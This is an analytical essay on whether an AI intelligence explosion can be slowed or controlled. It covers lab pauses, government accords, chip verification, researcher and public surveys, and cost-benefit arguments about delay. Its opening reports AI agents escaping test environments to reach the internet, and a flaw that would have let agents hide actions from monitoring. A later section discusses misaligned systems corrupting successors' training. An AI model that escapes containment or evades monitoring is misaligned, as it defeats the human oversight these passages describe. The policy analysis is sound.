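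But that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. One kind of training stopped for two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

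OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported that it also shelved a model it had planned to release that month.

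These pauses show that some voluntary delay is possible despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. The two at OpenAI lasted a total of 25 days, each followed an embarrassing incident, and the company itself decided when it was safe to continue. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the repairs were good enough. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

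Amodei proposed in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordinating a slower pace requires other companies to take part. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

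### What governments have agreed

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could make risks more visible, but it doesn't require anybody to slow down.

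In September, the United States and China also set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing uses "AI". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

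Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. Bessent saw no contradiction, and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

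An incident channel makes it less likely that one country will mistake an accident for an attack, and a rule about military decisions limits how armies use AI, but neither restricts what a company may build. The United States and the Soviet Union offer a hopeful precedent, since they were also rivals. They agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. They had also recently come close to nuclear war over Cuba, which had persuaded both that the danger was real.

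### Preparing to slow an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow once the explosion had begun. They propose that governments first find out what is happening inside AI companies. Developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and current reporting laws either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what to report.

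Companies might have to report how much of their research AI is doing, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Economists lack these figures when they try to estimate whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role. Outside auditors could work permanently inside a company, as government inspectors do in American nuclear power stations.

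Governments could then set conditions for continuing. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring adequate monitoring, keeping some systems on isolated networks, or limiting how much capability may rise in a given period. In their scenario of an intelligence explosion, software efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months. If a rule allowed one doubling every six months, the same progress would take four and a half years. The rule would work only if regulators could measure capability reliably and companies couldn't withhold their best systems from measurement.

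They also want data centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Without these, a government might have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

The remaining proposals would help society cope if progress accelerated anyway. Governments could write emergency plans, fund medical defences against engineered diseases and learn to use AI safely in their own work. But some defences can't be hurried much. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to patients one at a time.

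Aguirre proposes a firmer limit, with hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Governments could enforce the caps through law and through the chips themselves. He would also make developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. He thinks enforcement is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but that the political will is missing.

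### Checking chips and data centres

Rival countries would accept a cap or speed limit on AI development only if they could check that others were obeying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how countries might check this without revealing trade secrets or military information. It focuses on computing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

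Suppose a country declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips spent March training one permitted model. Inspectors would have four questions:

1. Did the training really produce this model in the way the country claims?
2. Does the model pass the agreed safety tests?
3. Did the chips do anything else in March?
4. Does the country have another data centre that it hasn't declared?

Inspectors could answer the first question by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training on a small group of computers that both sides trust, then comparing the results. Power meters would help with the third. If the declared training explains only 70% of the computation that the meters imply, the inspectors would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, or the chips could keep a secure log.

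Meters in known data centres can't detect hidden ones, but countries could also look for those through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying. A defector revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to find.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent kinds of check: chip features, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, six independent checks would together catch it 95% of the time. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also tell staff what to say in interviews. A cheat would also look for the weakest point. If inspectors catch 90% of violations on three of the four questions but only 20% on the fourth, a well-informed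 cheat would choose the fourth and face a 20% chance of getting caught.

Nobody could put the whole scheme into practice immediately. Baker and colleagues expect countries to find ways round the technical checks until researchers have substantially improved those checks, and they note that engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. Inspectors can also verify only the rule as written, so even perfect compliance would not protect against a dangerous model below the legal limit.

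These controls would be dangerous if misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow down every company except its favourite. If chips blocked forbidden work, whoever defined "forbidden" could block a competitor's work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the checks to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That would reduce the risk of abuse, but a single reluctant party could then block action in an emergency. Even without abuse, delay would postpone benefits such as medical treatments.

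### Delay, steering and prevention

A company that pauses alone can't gain much time. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. With a lead of that size, a company could pause to repair its security or investigate a suspicious model and still be ahead afterwards. If it paused for a year, the main effect would be to let another company take the lead. Longer delays need agreement among the leading companies, and probably between the United States and China.

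Improvements in software would gradually weaken an agreement that relied on counting chips. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, work that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller data centres, which would cost more and be more intrusive. A ban that included research into efficiency would slow these improvements, but that research would be harder to detect than a large training run.

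Grace argues that a delay can still be worthwhile even if it can't last forever. A rule that stops most dangerous projects for five years gives people five more years to work on alignment. This is a good reply to Vinge if people use the time well and the rule doesn't put somebody less careful in the lead.

Steering has better precedents than a long delay, because people have to give up less. Biologists continued most of their experiments after Asilomar, and the nuclear powers kept testing underground. Vinge hoped that machines which extend human abilities might be a safer route than independent ones, but he was sure only that they might give people more options, and he worried that they would create "a rather sinister elite". Aguirre's plan to build powerful tools without autonomy is a more restrictive form of steering. It also conflicts with the commercial incentive to build systems that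 can work unsupervised.

Permanent prevention has the weakest support. The cloning ban has lasted, but few people wanted to break it. Countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons sometimes got them despite inspections. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold for as long as anyone could build it, and even a small chance each year that somebody successfully broke it would add up over the decades. The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's bomb because other countries could still respond to one more nuclear power. A ban on superintelligence could survive a violation only if the violator's machine improved slowly enough for other countries to find and stop it.

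## Surveys: what researchers, forecasters and the public think

Whether other countries could catch a violator in time depends partly on how fast its machine would improve, and surveys show that AI researchers disagree about that. Surveys can't establish whether control is possible, because no respondent has seen a superintelligence. But if nearly all the people who build AI were confident that an intelligence explosion could not happen, that would be some reason for calm, and there is no such consensus.

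### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviewer asked whether they expected an intelligence explosion that would eventually continue without human help.

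Twenty of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, which they often expected to be harder for machines. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

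People can doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still worry about automated research. Eighteen of the researchers thought automated research would make other AI risks worse. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it, and a steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to cause this.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and their leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student said an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the companies had seen one objection to rapid progress after another turn out to be false, whereas sceptics said that companies exaggerate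 because they depend on investors. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, so the companies' optimism may partly reflect whom they attract.

The researchers were divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the actual danger, but a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Timing was another worry, since a limit that comes too early blocks useful work and one that comes too late is useless.

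According to the paper's abstract, almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how much of their research AI is doing. The detailed results give this weaker support, since only five of the 25 researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. The interviewer often hadn't asked about this directly, so others might have agreed, but five is not strong evidence of a consensus. Half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which would make transparency more important.

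These interviews are more useful for the reasons researchers gave than for the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25, or one in seven, took part. Ten of the 25 came through referrals or professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. One person developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted the interviews into some of them. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

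### Four waves of a larger survey

AI Impacts, the group that collected cases of resisted technologies, has surveyed far more researchers. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and asks mostly the same questions each time. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

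The survey asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column of the table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
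|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of them thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median researcher saw a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The researchers gave these answers before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

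In the most quoted question, researchers estimate how likely it is that future advances in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In the 2024 survey, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts combined this question with two similar ones, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

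Many of the researchers who see this danger are optimists overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of those surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace. A majority, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.

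In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

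About 26% of the 103 respondents said that recursive self-improvement already existed. The poll described it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue with little human involvement. A respondent could reasonably say that this is happening now by stressing "helping", or that it isn't by stressing "little human involvement". Even with a random sample of this size, the 26% could easily be off by eight points.

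### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks about extinction in three ways and gives each researcher one version at random. The first is the general question described above, the second covers only catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third covers only the next 100 years. A catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe from any cause, yet in 2023 the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general question. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

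Wording affects dates even more. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be automatable, the combined forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong as a measure of what the researchers believe, and it isn't clear which.

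AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods discusses a more extreme case, in which another group gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. AI Impacts replies that somebody who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. This is a fair defence against the charge that 5% means almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the researchers could tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

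The answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. In a survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their worries in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that their worries are more immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

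### Who answers

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Of those who answered a question about extinction, 51% put the chance at 10% or higher. They make up roughly 5% of everyone invited, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the others would have given a lower number, to about 95%, if all the others would have given at least 10%. The response rate alone can't narrow this range, so the 51% figure is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking that people who replied resemble those who didn't.

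AI Impacts has several reasons to think that campaigners for AI safety didn't produce the 5% median by answering in large numbers. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at a question about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else.

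If people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of such machines. A researcher who improves image recognition knows a lot about training AI systems, but perhaps little about whether governments could stop one. AI Impacts makes the modest claim that the estimates refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

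The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. If the divide that Field and colleagues found is real, including more company staff would make the forecast dates earlier.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer to nearly the same extinction question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. Small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who go to an event about existential risk are likely to be more worried than most.

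### Forecasters and their record

Some organisations ask about events that can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This bears on who would control advanced machines, which most questions about extinction leave out.

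The panel also disagreed about when governments would begin to restrict AI models before release. Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that models already had dangerous abilities. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make governments less likely to act, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

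Even careful forecasting questions are easy to misread. In an earlier round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description as the best fit in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Readers could mistake this for the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected.

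*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another panel, of 272 experts in 37 countries. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. "Catastrophe" means more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single bad computer virus could cause losses on that scale, so this 10% is a far milder claim than the 10% in AI Impacts' survey. At least 163 of the experts joined by invitation or a colleague's nomination, but others volunteered through a public form.

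Forecasters have tended to underestimate recent progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave an average of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is weak evidence on its own, because events with an 8.6% chance do happen. Stronger evidence comes from AI Impacts' surveys, in which researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. If researchers had been using all the available evidence, their later corrections should have gone in both directions.

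Their dates are therefore probably somewhat late, but that doesn't mean their estimates of danger are too low. Someone who misjudges how soon machines will solve hard mathematics problems can still be right about whether people could control them, and faster progress might also speed up safety research. There is no record against which to check the extinction estimates.

### What the public wants

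The public is more worried than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would escape human control. These figures aren't directly comparable with the researchers' median of 10%, because some people might call a 10% chance "somewhat likely". YouGov (2026) asked a milder question, letting 1,099 Americans choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

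Polls about what to do often come from organisations that already take a position. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The margin of error of 2.2 points covers only sampling error, not the effect of the wording. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept when the question doesn't mention what people would lose by waiting. The 64% also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe. The poll also found that Americans' knowledge of AI was broad but not deep, so many of them may have been thinking about superhuman AI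 for the first time.

The AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for regulation, reported that 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, according to NDTV. That figure includes both people who only want companies to label fake videos and people who want to halt all research. Another of the poll's results is more informative, because the question included a drawback: 65% said that American companies should pace their development even if China doesn't agree to a common pace. Vinge expected fear of a rival to defeat any restraint, but this suggests that most Americans don't share that fear, or don't think it decisive.

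This support may be shallow. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and a rule that made those chatbots worse or more expensive might be less popular than one that applied only to machines nobody has built. The polls would be a better guide to whether people think control is worthwhile if pollsters asked respondents whether they would still support it given a specific drawback, such as a five-year delay in new cancer treatments.

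## Moral arguments: whether controlling the singularity is worth the cost

If slowing AI down delayed new cancer treatments by five years, a great many people would die who could have been saved, so anyone who wants to slow it down has to say what the delay would achieve. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. If they are right, control makes the worst outcome less likely and the best one more likely. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how much control would change the odds and on whose interests count.

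### What people could lose

Extinction would kill everyone alive, and it may be worse than those deaths alone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risk of extinction affects people's choices, notes that extinction would also end human history and heritage and prevent whatever future might have followed.

People might instead survive but permanently lose their say in how society is run. Suppose machines ran the economy and the courts and took good care of everyone. A generation that disliked this arrangement could not change it, whereas people can hope to outlast or overthrow a bad human government.

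Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make such losses more likely. First, AI could advance faster than society can adapt. Computer security might keep up, because AI could speed up defence there as much as attack, but vaccines and other physical defences would lag behind.

The second is loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they lose the expertise to find faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

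The third is unchecked power. Courts, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest military lead might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A ruler who could replace them with machines would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

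Chan and colleagues call all three dangers uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people a warning. It could also speed up safety research, and the technology might spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power.

Solving alignment would not remove all of these dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that the outcome does not depend on alignment alone. It imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An aligned superintelligence could give good advice in such a crisis, but people would still have to understand it and agree on it. Some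 agreements also have to be made early. While no country has much more power than the others, they might promise to share it, but the winner of an intelligence explosion would have little reason to make that promise.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would also make people lose the very good outcome that Muehlhauser and Salamon describe, even without a catastrophe. The risk of losing that outcome is therefore a reason both to want control and to worry about too much of it.

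### A small cut in a large risk

Suppose a safety programme lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.25 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.75%. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the programme saves 0.0025 × 8.2 billion, or about 20 million, lives in expectation. This figure is an average, because the programme has a 1 in 400 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference.

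Even if the programme cost $100 billion, that would be about $5,000 for each life it could be expected to save. Rich countries routinely accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent.

The multiplication is correct, but the 0.25 is invented. No survey or experiment shows how much a given programme would reduce the danger. If the true figure is 0.0025 points, the result is 200,000 lives instead, and if the programme would mainly help companies build dangerous machines sooner, the result is negative.

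### People who don't exist yet

The total becomes much larger if future people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom started from the opposite concern, that every delay in technology wastes resources that could have supported vast numbers of happy lives. But humanity might last for billions of years. If it could last one billion, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of delay. This is far longer than any delay people are considering, so Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed.

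One objection is that a person who is never born has lost nothing. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, what matters is how an action affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would then be terrible for the 8.2 billion people alive today, but the absence of later generations would add little to the harm beyond the disappointment of people who had hoped for them.

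A different objection is that counting enormous numbers of possible future people lets tiny probabilities dominate every decision. Suppose the future could hold 100 trillion people. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save 100,000 lives in expectation, so it would rank above a project certain to save 50,000. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, or rule out that the first project would slightly raise the risk of extinction.

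The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, shares this discomfort. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" in 2016 at the thought of politicians taking literally Bostrom's claim that an almost imperceptible cut in extinction risk outweighs 100 million lives.

Both objections are reasonable, but neither defeats the argument based on people now alive. If researchers' estimates of 5% or 10% are roughly right, the probability isn't tiny. An airline would ground a plane with a 5% chance of crashing without needing to consider the passengers' unborn descendants. One researcher's contribution may still be minute, like one vote in an election, but a government or a large AI company can change the odds more.

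*The Paradox of Doom* points out that believing in the danger can make people less willing to pay to prevent it, because if they think the world may soon end, it makes sense for them to enjoy what they have now.

### What a year of delay costs

Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in about 60 million more deaths. A 0.7% risk of extinction also amounts to about 60 million expected deaths, so a one-year delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to reduce it by three or four points.

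The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths is optimistic. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.35 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out the better lives people might lead with superintelligence, which count against delay. Future generations and the ways people could lose control without dying are missing too, and both count in favor of delay.

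Any argument for delaying superintelligence also has to account for other threats. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that a superintelligence could protect people from dangers such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. For example, if other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it has to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to lower the total.

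Above all, a delay must postpone the danger as well as the benefits to be worthwhile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that pausing all science for a year would do as much good as harm if new technology brought an added danger of about 0.13% a year, starting immediately unless science paused. The experts it draws on estimated this danger at about 0.04%, and superforecasters at 0.002%. If a pause can't postpone the danger, it does only harm. Superintelligence may well be much more dangerous than the average scientific advance, so those percentages don't settle whether to pause AI. But a rule that held up medical AI while a secret laboratory carried on would still delay the benefits without postponing the danger.

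### Bostrom's case for moving fast

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out when building superintelligence would be best for people already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If nobody builds it, 170,000 people will keep dying every day, eventually including everyone now alive.

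In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, who has such a low death rate that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching the machine carries a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the prize is so large. If medicine gained people only another 20 years, so that they had 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

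That model offers only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *P* be the current probability of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch. Rearranged, his condition for waiting longer is

*rP* > (1 − *P*)*m*₀ − *m*₁.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is roughly the share of people who die during a year of waiting but would have survived with a launch. The table gives the best wait in years, calculated from his formula.

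| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Each year's fall in risk is a percentage of the risk that remains, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting usually reduces it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

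Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay, though. He uses 2.5% a year, because somebody with 40 years left has on average a one-in-forty chance of dying in each of them. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population, because most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in the formula raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait is somewhat shorter than that, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but the case for haste is still weaker than the table suggests.

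Several refinements can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the same eight-month wait becomes two and a half years, because distant centuries of life count for little. If life after superintelligence would also be far better than life now, this impatience can instead favour an earlier launch. People may also value extra years less the more they have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and Bostrom finds that this kind of caution lengthens the wait.

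He also expects safety research to go fastest just after engineers have built the machine, when they can study it directly. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to move quickly until the machine exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be shorter if the machine passes safety tests and longer if it fails. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

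### Whose lives, and who agreed

The best date for the singularity differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old loses little from a ten-year delay, but a 75-year-old with heart disease may die before it ends. Bostrom concludes that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should choose an earlier date, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

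Someone could reply that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, and that young people have a stronger claim not to have their lives put at risk. Bostrom answers that old people's extra years seem less valuable mainly because of poor health, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

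Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of people who die. Because his simplest model averages over everyone, a 90% chance of killing everybody is equivalent to a certainty of killing nine people out of ten, and both are acceptable under the model. Most people would consider the certain killing to be mass murder, however long the survivors lived. Bostrom offers that model only as a starting point, but he doesn't address in his later models whether it is permissible for anyone to impose such a risk on others.

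Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He also doubts that the model captures what people want, because he expects that most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. The polls suggest that a majority wouldn't currently agree to go ahead. But delay is also imposed on people without their consent, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. Requiring a majority decides which group has to give way, and it seems fairer than leaving the choice to a few companies.

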